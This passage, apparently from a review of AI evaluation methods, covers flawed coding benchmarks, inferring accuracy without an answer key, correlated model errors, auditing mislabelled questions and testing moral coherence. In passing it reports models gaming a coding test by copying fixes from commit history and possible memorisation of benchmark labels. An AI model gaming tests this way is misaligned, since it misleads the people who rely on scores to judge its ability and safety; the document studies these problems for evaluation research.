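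The audit could reveal little about the opposite fault, lax tests, because o3 would tend to pass problems that had them. *SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) measured a related gap using 303 repair tasks from 75 Python projects. Each task had ordinary functional tests and separate tests for requirements taken from real reviewers' comments. Of 644 repairs that passed the ordinary tests, 221 (34%) broke at least one of the reviewers' requirements. METR's maintainers had rejected a larger share of passing code, but they could object to anything, whereas Li's tests checked only stated requirements.

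### What a pass rate of 80.3% implies

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind. After auditing the test's 731 public tasks, it withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, a date given in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision on each task, classing 200 (27.4% of the public tasks) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both counts leave out any broken tasks that the filter missed.

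The faults included tests that were too strict, task descriptions that left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour, and tests that checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one case in which the instructions asked for one space but the hidden test expected two.

According to OpenAI, the best models' pass rate on these 731 tasks had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. Even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about 75 broken ones to reach 587. At least 10 points of the score must therefore come from tasks that OpenAI considers unfit to measure ability. The minimum is 7.7 points using the agents' count of broken tasks and 14.4 using the engineers'.

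Low-coverage tests could explain those 10 points without any contamination. A model that has never seen the answer can pass a task with such tests, whether its fix is incomplete or complete. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

Low coverage does not explain everything, though. Even if a model passed every task in that category, at least 5.0 points by the engineers' count, or 3.6 by the agents', would have to come from tasks with other faults. Some of these tasks may also have had lax tests, because the engineers often found several faults in one task. A model may also have passed a "broken" task by guessing what a vague description left out.

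The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied the correct fix during the test from the project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code. This is gaming, but models can do it even if the answer was not in their training data. When OpenAI looked for memorised answers in February, it found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model produced a complete fix word for word. The pass rate shows that something other than success on sound tasks contributed to the score, but not how much came from lax tests, lucky guesses, copying or memory.

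### Do flawed questions change the ranking?

If flaws affect all models about equally, removing the flawed questions should change the scores but not the models' ranking. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to check this. An AI agent inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major flaw, one that makes a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks. The share ranged from 13% for mathematics to 42% for safety and alignment.

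The agent is itself an imperfect judge. When people reviewed 56 of its major findings, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. It also missed some real flaws, clearly identifying 14 of the 21 that the maintainers of one benchmark had independently set out to fix.

Wang and colleagues then recalculated the public rankings without the flagged tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, removing tasks with major flaws raised the scores of the top 15 systems by four to five points. The top three kept their places, and most of the others moved by no more than two places. Also removing tasks with minor flaws raised scores by 11 to 13 points and moved some systems by up to eight places, but the top three again kept theirs.

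After the removal, only 0.8 points separated fourth place from fifteenth, so a small change in score could move a system eight places. Removing tasks at random from a set of a few hundred could also have reordered the systems, and the published rankings do not include that comparison.

The ranking changed more on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. Without the flagged tasks, three systems built on a coding agent called ForgeCode gained only six to eight points, while most others in the top 15 gained 11 to 15. One of the three fell from fifth place to twelfth. They gained less because they had passed more of the flagged tasks than the others had. Perhaps they were better at working out unstated requirements, or had some knowledge of the answers.

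Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, tested ten models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They used language models to flag questions that appeared online, questions with clues in the answer options, and questions that broke educators' rules for writing exams. Removing either of the first two types left the models' ranking unchanged. Removing the third type moved no model by more than two places. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.927 with the old one, compared with 0.986 when they removed the same number of questions at random.

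The shift was therefore larger than chance would explain, but it was among models with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth, but only two points had originally separated first place from fourth. The four weakest models, which were further apart, kept their places.

Balepur and colleagues also report that models tend to do better on questions that are available online and worse on badly written ones. The evidence about badly written questions is more convincing, since the pattern appeared in all 11 benchmarks where they could make the comparison, while the pattern for online questions appeared in only four of 12. A question's presence online is also a rough sign of contamination, because it does not show that any model trained on it. Even if every model did, equal exposure would raise all the scores without changing the models'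 ranking.

Replacing a whole benchmark can have a larger effect. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so not all of the change came from flaws in the old one.

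A customer choosing between two models that are far apart needs only a stable ranking, but a developer deciding whether a model has become dangerous needs to know its level of ability. OpenAI uses coding results in its own safety decisions, and removing flawed tasks can change a score by ten points without changing the order at the top.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard should appear without an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. That subset would need to be chosen carefully, because an audit that starts from failed tasks, as OpenAI's did in February, will mostly find tests that are too strict, and removing only those will raise almost every model's score. To find tests that are too lax, auditors also have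 to check answers that passed, or look for patterns in many models' answers that suggest a wrong grade.

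## Can competence be inferred without a reliable answer key?

Patterns in many test-takers' answers can reveal how competent each of them is, even without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem in medicine, where several observers may record different facts about the same patient and nobody can check who was right. Batchelder and Romney (1988), in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, addressed it for anthropologists who question people about a culture the anthropologists don't know. Both methods rely on the fact that people who are usually right must usually agree with each other, while people who guess agree only by luck.

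### Competence from agreement

Batchelder and Romney assume that each question has one correct answer, the same for everyone, that people's responses are independent of one another given that answer, and that each person's reliability is the same on every question. In the simplest version, a person knows the answer with probability D, called competence, and otherwise guesses "yes" or "no" with equal probability. Their accuracy is then (1 + D)/2, so someone with a competence of 0.8 is right 90% of the time.

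Take a test on which half the correct answers are "yes". Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, their agreement rate is

M₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Writing the accuracies in terms of competence simplifies this to

2M₁₂ − 1 = D₁D₂.

With only two judges, this equation has many solutions. An agreement rate of 74% could come from judges who are right 90% and 80% of the time, or 98% and 75%. A third judge adds one unknown but two equations, which is enough to solve for all three:

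D₁ = √[(2M₁₂ − 1)(2M₁₃ − 1) / (2M₂₃ − 1)].

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The products of each pair's competences are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Judge 1's competence is √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, and the same calculation gives 0.6 and 0.4 for judges 2 and 3. So we can infer without an answer key that the judges are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

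However, the square root could also be negative. If every answer in the key were reversed, judges who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would become right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, but they would agree with each other just as often. Batchelder and Romney show that the data cannot rule out this reversal, and they suggest choosing the solution in which most people do better than chance.

Judges who are biased towards one answer can agree without being competent: two who always say "yes" agree on everything, even if they know nothing. Batchelder and Romney therefore give a second formula based on the covariance between two judges' answers, which is zero if either judge always gives the same answer. This formula works whatever the judges' biases, but the researcher has to know what share of the correct answers are "yes".

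### Recovering the answers

We can then use the competences to make a best guess at the answer key. The vote of a judge with competence D has a weight of ln[(1 + D)/(1 − D)], the logarithm of the odds that the judge is right. If judge 1 says "yes" and the two weaker judges say "no", "no" narrowly wins but is only about 51% likely to be correct. If judge 1 were right 95% of the time, its vote would outweigh the other two.

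Dawid and Skene's method also covers questions with more than two possible answers. It starts from a rough key, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each observer makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those error rates to recompute the probability of each answer, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

Batchelder and Romney report a test in which 41 undergraduates answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The researchers accurately reconstructed the answer key without using it in the analysis, and their estimates of the students' competence correlated highly with those based on the real key. The method needs only 17 people to determine the answers to 95% of the questions with 95% confidence if the average person is right 75% of the time, and only six if the average is 90%.

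### When judges share a mistake

All of this depends on the judges making independent errors. If judges 2 and 3 learned from the same unreliable source, their accuracies could still be 80% and 70%, but they could both be wrong on 15% of the questions, compared with 6% if their errors were independent. Their agreement rate would then rise from 62% to 80%, while their agreement with judge 1 would not change.

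| | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Judge 2 | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| Judge 3 | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The best judge now ranks last because it doesn't make the mistakes the other two share. The data can't reveal this error, since three competences can be chosen to fit three agreement rates exactly. A fourth judge would help because four competences would then have to fit six agreement rates. They might not fit, which would show that something was wrong.

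Adding judges doesn't help if they all share the same mistakes. Suppose the judges all studied one textbook that is wrong on 20% of the questions. Each judge independently gives the textbook's answer 90% of the time, and is therefore right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. Any two of them agree on 82% of the questions, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 90%. More judges or questions only make that estimate more precise, because the method recovers the textbook's answers instead of the correct ones. Anthropologists may accept this, since they often study what a culture holds to be correct, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether a language model is right.

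Differences in difficulty can have a similar effect without any shared belief. If everyone knows the answers to half the questions and guesses on the rest, each person is right 75% of the time, but the formula gives 85%.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) finds the same limit for AI judges that give numerical scores. Researchers cannot identify an error common to all the judges from the scores and the disagreements between them without further assumptions or an external check.

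### How correlated are language models' errors?

Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on one leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. For 349 models on another, it was 42%, against 13% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key, they overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than that one and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones.

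Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such correlations cost. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The key for the 1,000 questions was the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

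9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The majority of the nine models was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a simple majority on these questions, at 70.7%, but slightly better on another set. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

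People disagree about many of these questions, so a "wrong" answer may just be a minority view. But Kohli found only about 2.7 effective votes even on the questions where at least 80% of people gave the same answer.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

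p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

One comparison used simple classifiers trained to read truth or falsehood from the models' internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving both error rates would reduce that share to 4.2%. In the actual data, pairing models across families lowered the share from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

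Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove some shared errors without a key. A model that accepts both the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the claim that it is greater must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. This method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it can't distinguish two models that accept the false claim and reject the true one from two models that are right.

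Estimates based on pairwise correlations can also understate how often all the models in a group fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate is uncertain, and the answer key may be wrong on some of them.

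### Finding the wrong labels

That possibility suggests a way to audit an answer key without asking people to check every question. Stronger models should match a correct answer in the key more often than weaker models do, and an incorrect one less often. Land and Bikel (2026) turned this into a statistical test in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*.

They used the four-parameter logistic model, which adds two quantities to the two-parameter model of ability, difficulty and discrimination:

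P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

P is now the probability that a model's answer matches the key, whether or not the key is right. The floor, c, is this probability for a very weak model, which may match the key by guessing. The ceiling, d, is the probability for an extremely strong model. It should be close to 1 if the key is right, but may be close to 0 if the key is wrong, in which case the curve falls as ability rises.

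On a two-option question with a floor of 0.5, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 1 matches the key 94% of the time if d is 1 and 6% if d is 0. For a model with an ability of −1, the figures are 56% and 44%. A strong model's disagreement with the key is therefore much better evidence that the key is wrong than a weak model's.

Ranking questions by their estimated d caught many of the mistakes, but it had two weaknesses. Nearly two thirds of the estimates were above 0.999, so they could not separate one question from another, and the fitting procedure sometimes settled on a bad solution. One mislabelled question got a d of 0.73. Land and Bikel therefore fitted every question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and let the other three question parameters adjust each time. Their indicator is

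Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1),

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model, a measure of how well the curve fits the answers. A positive value means that the answers look more like those to a question with a wrong key.

The data came from 114 models released between 2023 and 2026 and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks ask which of several responses is better, and three are multiple-choice tests of mathematics and science. Land and Bikel left out models whose patterns of right and wrong answers nearly matched another model's. They also dropped questions that had no clear leading answer or on which all the general-purpose models agreed, which left 19,164 questions.

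The method still needs a key that is mostly right. Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 questions on which generally accurate models tended to match the key, then held those abilities fixed while testing each question. This also avoids Batchelder and Romney's problem of complete reversal, because the sound part of the key shows which models are strong.

Some of the mistakes they found are obvious. In one question, Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the key gives their total over 30 days as 150. The correct answer, 240, is not among the options. In another, a user asks how to beat his wife at checkers, and the response marked as better is a refusal. Many errors came from older datasets that benchmark designers copied without checking.

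### How good is the detector?

Among the 200 questions with the highest Δℓ, 95% were mislabelled, not counting questions where the choice was a matter of taste. A simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key, reached 91.5%, so most of the information seems to come from strong models' disagreement with the key. Of the 874 questions with a positive Δℓ, 81% were either mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the rest. Because the rest is a much larger group, that 3% is roughly 550 questions, compared with about 700 among those flagged, so the indicator missed a large share of the bad questions.

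These percentages depend on the judgement of GPT-5.4, which read strong models' arguments for and against each label and decided whether the label was correct. People did not relabel all 20,986 questions. If strong models share a misconception, it could both raise a question's Δℓ and lead GPT-5.4 to judge that the key is wrong. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Removing it from the group barely changed the ranking, so its own votes had little effect, but the remaining models could still share its mistakes. Land and Bikel reviewed the top flagged questions by hand and confirmed many of the errors, but found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a label when the choice was a matter of taste.

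Land and Bikel assumed that the answer key was correct for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written and checked by experts, but six of its 165 questions had a positive Δℓ. These may be false alarms. Weaker models answered them almost at random, while stronger ones converged on the same plausible wrong option. A wrong key would produce the same pattern, so the models' answers alone are not enough to distinguish a wrong key from a shared mistake. Kim and colleagues found that better models make more similar mistakes, so this problem could get worse as models improve. Land and Bikel therefore treat a high Δℓ as a reason to review a question, not to change its label.

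The fit excluded the 27 questions on which every general-purpose model rejected the key. Land and Bikel inspected each one and judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be matters of taste. Most of the 27 came from one benchmark, RM-Bench, so the result may not apply to Chen's 17 mathematics problems, but it is a good reason to check them.

### Wrong labels as a measuring instrument

A wrong label can also help distinguish a model that works out answers from one that has memorised the key. Both give the same response when the key is right, but when it is wrong, the model that works out the answer should usually disagree with it and the other should agree. GPT-5.2's unlikely successes on flawed programming tasks were informative for the same reason.

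Land and Bikel applied this idea to the six reward models in their data. A reward model scores responses by how good people would find them, and developers use those scores to train other models. On the benchmarks that compare responses, one of the six, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the detected mislabels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Most of these questions offer two responses, so a model choosing at random would agree about half the time, and weak judgement alone would not produce 78%. If the model had learned some of the wrong labels and otherwise behaved like its peers, it would have had to learn about 65% of them, since 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.38 ≈ 0.78.

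Contamination is one explanation. Skywork's developers trained the model on 40 million pairs of responses from public preference datasets, which overlap with the sources of these benchmarks. Another is over-optimisation, in which developers use public benchmarks to decide how to create training data or which version of a model to keep. The model may then pick up a benchmark's quirks without training on its questions. Skywork's model could also have learned a similar labelling rule elsewhere, such as a preference for very short answers. Land and Bikel could not distinguish between these explanations using the model's answers, and could not search the training data because Skywork has not released it for this version.

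New questions labelled by the same faulty rules could narrow the possibilities. A model that had only memorised the old labels should stop agreeing with the mistakes in the new ones, while a model that had learned the rules would continue to agree. Continued agreement would not show whether the model had learned the rules from the benchmark or from somewhere else.

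## What can a grade show when people disagree about what a good answer is?

When Land and Bikel searched answer keys for wrong labels, they set aside the questions that were a matter of taste. In some evaluations, that would be most of them. Reasonable people disagree about whether a joke is toxic, whether a blunt reply is helpful and when a lie is acceptable, and checking the key more carefully will not settle these disagreements. Correcting for a judge's error rates does not help either, because the correction assumes every answer is right or wrong.

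### Rankings under several standards

Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer patients' questions. Some staff want frank answers, while others want the model to send patients to a doctor whenever there is doubt. The staff write a rubric for each view and grade three models with both rubrics.

| | Frankness | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model C | 0.5 | 0.4 |

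If frankness gets a weight of w and caution gets 1 − w, model A's total is

0.8w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.3w,

and model B's total is 0.6 whatever the weight. A therefore ranks above B only if frankness gets more than a third of the weight. The weight can express how much each rubric matters or how likely it is to be the right one.

Some conclusions do not depend on the weight. Model C comes last however the two rubrics are weighted, because A and B both beat it on each. If the hospital requires a total of at least 0.55, B always qualifies, while A qualifies only if frankness gets at least a sixth of the weight. The staff may also disagree less than they think, since they should all prefer A if they would all give frankness between 40% and 70% of the weight.

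A weighted total also assumes that a point on one rubric is worth as much as a point on the other. If the graders spread their caution scores twice as widely, B's lead on caution would grow from 0.1 to 0.2. A would then win only if the other rubric had more than half the weight, and C would still be last.

More testing would make the six scores more precise, but it would never reveal w, which depends on what the hospital should want. In statistical terms, the graded replies identify how frank and how cautious each model is, but not which model is better overall.

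### Three explanations for a low grade

Model A may have scored 0.5 for caution because it does not know which symptoms need a doctor. It may also have wrongly assumed that the hospital wanted frank answers, or it may competently follow a standard of frankness in every setting. Its 0.8 for frankness makes general incompetence less likely, but does not show that it could be cautious if it tried.

Two more tests would help to separate these explanations. The hospital could mention in the background material that its policy is to refer doubtful cases, without telling the model to act on it. It could then give the model the caution rubric with an explicit instruction to follow it.

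| Explanation | Caution score when the policy is mentioned | Caution score when the model is told to follow the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot do the task | Stays low | Stays low |
| Misread which standard applied | Rises | Rises |
| Follows a different standard | Stays low | Rises |

A model might ignore even the explicit instruction, which would look like inability. Asking it to grade other replies by the caution rubric would show whether it at least understands the rubric.

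*MOREBENCH* (2025) is a collection of moral dilemmas with rubrics in which professional philosophers listed the considerations a good analysis should include. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, three leading models earned only 68% to 72% of the available marks for their written analyses. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) had the models write rubrics themselves, as the philosophers had done. The models' rubrics captured 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics, so the models evidently knew of considerations that they had left out of their analyses.

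However, the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B captured 86%, although its written analyses had earned only 54%. If a small model can match the leading ones at listing considerations, the listing task is a poor test of the harder part of moral reasoning, which is weighing those considerations against each other. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing and weighing are different tasks.

They also judged that 44% of the philosophers' rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those rubrics to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. Scores would probably have risen somewhat even if the rewriting had not improved the rubrics, because a more general criterion is usually easier to satisfy.

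### When one rater would accept two answers

Even a single rater may think that a comment could defensibly be labelled either "toxic" or "not toxic", depending on what "toxic" means. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. They distinguish a forced choice, in which the rater must pick one label, from a response set, which contains every label the rater would accept.

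Suppose 30% of raters choose "toxic" for a comment and 70% choose "not toxic". If all of them would reject the other label, 30% find "toxic" acceptable. But if three in ten of those who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", the share is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.51.

A moderator who removes anything that at least half of raters could call toxic would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, even though the forced choices are identical in both. Guerdan and colleagues proved that, under their model of how raters choose, forced choices identify the response sets only if the instructions tell raters what to do when several labels seem right, for instance by offering a "maybe" option.

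This matters when an evaluator picks a language model to act as judge, usually by choosing the one whose forced choices best match people's. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine judges, Guerdan and colleagues found that this method could select a judge that performed as much as 31% worse than the one selected by comparing response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight judges, the usual method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh on a toxicity task. But when there was at least a 30% chance that a person who chose "not toxic" would also accept "toxic", Mistral Small matched people's decisions about what to remove more often than any other judge.

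That 30% is an assumption, because the existing datasets contained only people's forced choices and not their response sets. Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of values based on how the language models behaved when asked for both kinds of rating. If people never accepted a second label, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge. The experiments show that the choice of judge can depend on whether people would accept a second label, which evaluators rarely measure, but they don't show how often this happens.

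Measuring it may require only a small sample. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for all of them. The simulated people were unusually regular, though, because the chance of accepting a second label was the same for every item in a task. Real raters would probably need a larger sample.

Response sets let the moderator decide what to do with doubtful comments, though they do not settle what counts as toxic. When raters are forced to choose a single answer, how those comments are treated depends on the raters' habits.

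### Moral performance and moral competence

Moral questions add a further difficulty because people often care about why a model gave an answer as well as what the answer was. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from the use of it on particular occasions.

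Haas and colleagues describe three problems with inferring competence from performance. One is the facsimile problem, which is that a model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training data without doing any moral reasoning itself. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains that nothing about a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in that answer. A thoughtful response to a famous dilemma is weak evidence of competence because a model without competence may give one too, just as a pass is weak evidence of safety when unsafe models usually pass.

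Haas and colleagues propose using new questions that make imitation less likely to succeed. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's authors teaches. Such a case has probably attracted little commentary that a model could copy. The researchers also want evaluators to repeat each question in different words and formats, since models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

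Multidimensionality is the problem that what matters morally depends on the context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. An evaluator can therefore vary these details in a scenario and check that the model's answer changes when the lie is for a surprise party but stays the same when only the day changes.

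This test needs its own standard, because somebody has to decide which details are relevant. People agree that the day of the week doesn't matter, but they disagree about whether it matters that the person in danger is a relative. The test works best where people agree about which details are relevant, even if they disagree about the verdict.

The third problem, pluralism, is that morality varies across cultures and areas of life. Haas and colleagues suggest that developing evaluations for particular cultures may take a global effort. In the hospital example, this would mean writing more rubrics, and someone would still have to decide which applied to a given patient.

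### Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict

If reasonable people can reach different verdicts, perhaps evaluators should grade how a model reaches its verdict. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue for this in *Beyond Verdicts*, after surveying 69 evaluation papers from 2020 to 2025. Some of those papers assessed models' justifications, but according to the summary of the survey in *Position* (2026), they mostly relied on surface checks or subjective ratings and did not test whether the reasoning supported the decision.

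A grade also depends on the choice of scenarios. Many tests give the model a short story containing only relevant facts. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that models did at least as well as people on stories like these but had trouble picking out the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Real situations include irrelevant facts, so the usual tests may overestimate models' moral reasoning.

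Even a good grader of arguments may be a poor guide to moral judgement. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 on 156 dilemmas from four classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma and compared them in pairs, and the training rewarded the arguments that won. Before training, the model judged arguments reasonably well. When it picked the same argument whichever one came first, its choice matched people's 78.5% of the time.

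After training, the model used words such as "must" and "should" more often and gave its advice more directly. On difficult dilemmas from another benchmark, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But when two people in a conflict each told their side, it agreed with whoever was telling the story in 44% of cases, compared with 45% before. Its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

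The experiment used one small model, and matching a fable to its moral is only a rough test of judgement. Still, the training made the model more consistent in one respect but not in another. Consistency was also easy to produce without training. Adding four carefully chosen examples to the prompt cut the original model's order reversals to 2.1%, but it also raised the rate at which the model accepted the user's framing of a problem from 5% to 29%.

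### Testing for coherence

An evaluator who cannot say which verdict is right can still ask whether a model's verdicts fit together. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, propose four conditions that they think any coherent policy must meet, whatever its values. They measure each one from how often a model takes a particular action:

- Verdict stability (S): rewording a scenario without changing anything morally relevant should not change how often the model acts.
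- Monotonicity (M): as the stakes rise, the rate should move in one direction or stay the same. M is the net change divided by the total movement, with a correction for noise. If the rate goes from 20% to 40%, 30%, 60% and 80%, the net change is 60 points and the total movement is 80, so M is 0.75 before the correction.
- Decisiveness (D): the model should not choose as if by flipping a coin. D is the average of 1 − 4p(1 − p) over the levels of stakes, where p is the rate. It is 0 if the model acts half the time and 0.64 if it acts 90% of the time.
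- Pareto viability (P): if everyone affected prefers one option and everyone in authority permits it, the model should choose it. P is 2c − 1, where c is how often it does.

The overall score is the fourth root of S × M × D × P, with a negative P counted as zero, so a model that scores zero on any condition scores zero overall.

Libert and colleagues tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model works for a financial service and a customer asks what happens to their data. Its instructions are to be helpful but to link to the privacy policy instead of giving details. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario at each of five levels of stakes and ran every combination 100 times. They also ran trials in which extra information settled what the model should do.

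No model met all four conditions in all three jobs. Average scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.75, and a good score in one job did not predict a good score in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on a chemical spill and 0.21 on the privacy question. For eight of the nine models, rewording a scenario could change how often the model acted by more than 50 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the largest change was 99 points. Two evaluators who each tried only one wording could therefore have reported very different rates for the same model.

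Libert and colleagues conclude that such agents are not currently "the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply". Three scenarios are weak evidence for this, especially as several models scored close to 1 on the chemical spill, and the nine models tested did not include the strongest available by late 2026. The results still raise the question of whether models have a stable moral policy for evaluators to infer. If a model has one that the wording of a scenario distorts, averaging over many wordings would help to recover it. If it has none, the average would describe only the wordings the evaluator happened to use. Libert and colleagues say their data fit both possibilities.

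### Coherent models with bad values

On the privacy question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the customer the details almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 held them back 85% to 90% of the time. They scored 0.81 and 0.80. Libert and colleagues see this as a strength, because a model can score well with either policy if it follows it consistently. But a model could also score well with a bad policy. In another job, a confused elderly customer has already turned down an upgrade because of the cost. A model that always recommended the upgrade, even if it cost half the customer's monthly pension, would get full marks for stability, monotonicity and decisiveness, and full marks overall if it also did the right thing whenever extra information settled the matter.

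The overall score can also hide a failure on the one condition that has a right answer. Claude's Pareto viability on the privacy question was 0.43, which means it chose the wrong option in more than a quarter of the settled cases. In some of those cases, it insisted on giving the details after the legal team had warned that they contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

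People can dispute the conditions. Someone who thinks two options are equally good might consider it coherent to choose between them at random, but the decisiveness condition penalises this. Libert and colleagues also warn that training a model to score well could make it follow rigid rules, because the easiest way to be stable and decisive is to hold a firm preference. They recommend using the test for evaluation, not as a training target. A low score is more informative than a high one, because large swings between equivalent wordings count against a model under almost any moral view, while a high score is compatible with many views, including terrible ones.

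### Are models held to a higher standard than people?

People are inconsistent too. Psychologists designed many existing moral tests to expose human biases, and the philosophers behind *MOREBENCH* often broke the benchmark's rules. According to Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. If so, it seems unfair to deny that a model is morally competent because it fails tests that most people might fail.

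One reason to ask for more evidence from a model than from a person is that the same performance can be stronger evidence of competence in the person. Someone who gives a good answer to an obscure dilemma has probably not read hundreds of discussions of it, whereas a model may have. We can therefore ask for more evidence from the model while applying the same definition of competence to both.

This does not justify requiring perfect coherence from models but not from people. A hospital deciding whether a model should take over some of a nurse's work would benefit from comparing the model with nurses on the same reworded cases, but Libert and colleagues tested no people. Even if the model and the nurses were equally inconsistent, the risks could differ, because nurses vary in which wordings mislead them, while a phrase that misleads one copy of a model is likely to mislead every copy the hospital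 uses.

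## What does a score show after models or developers have optimised for it?

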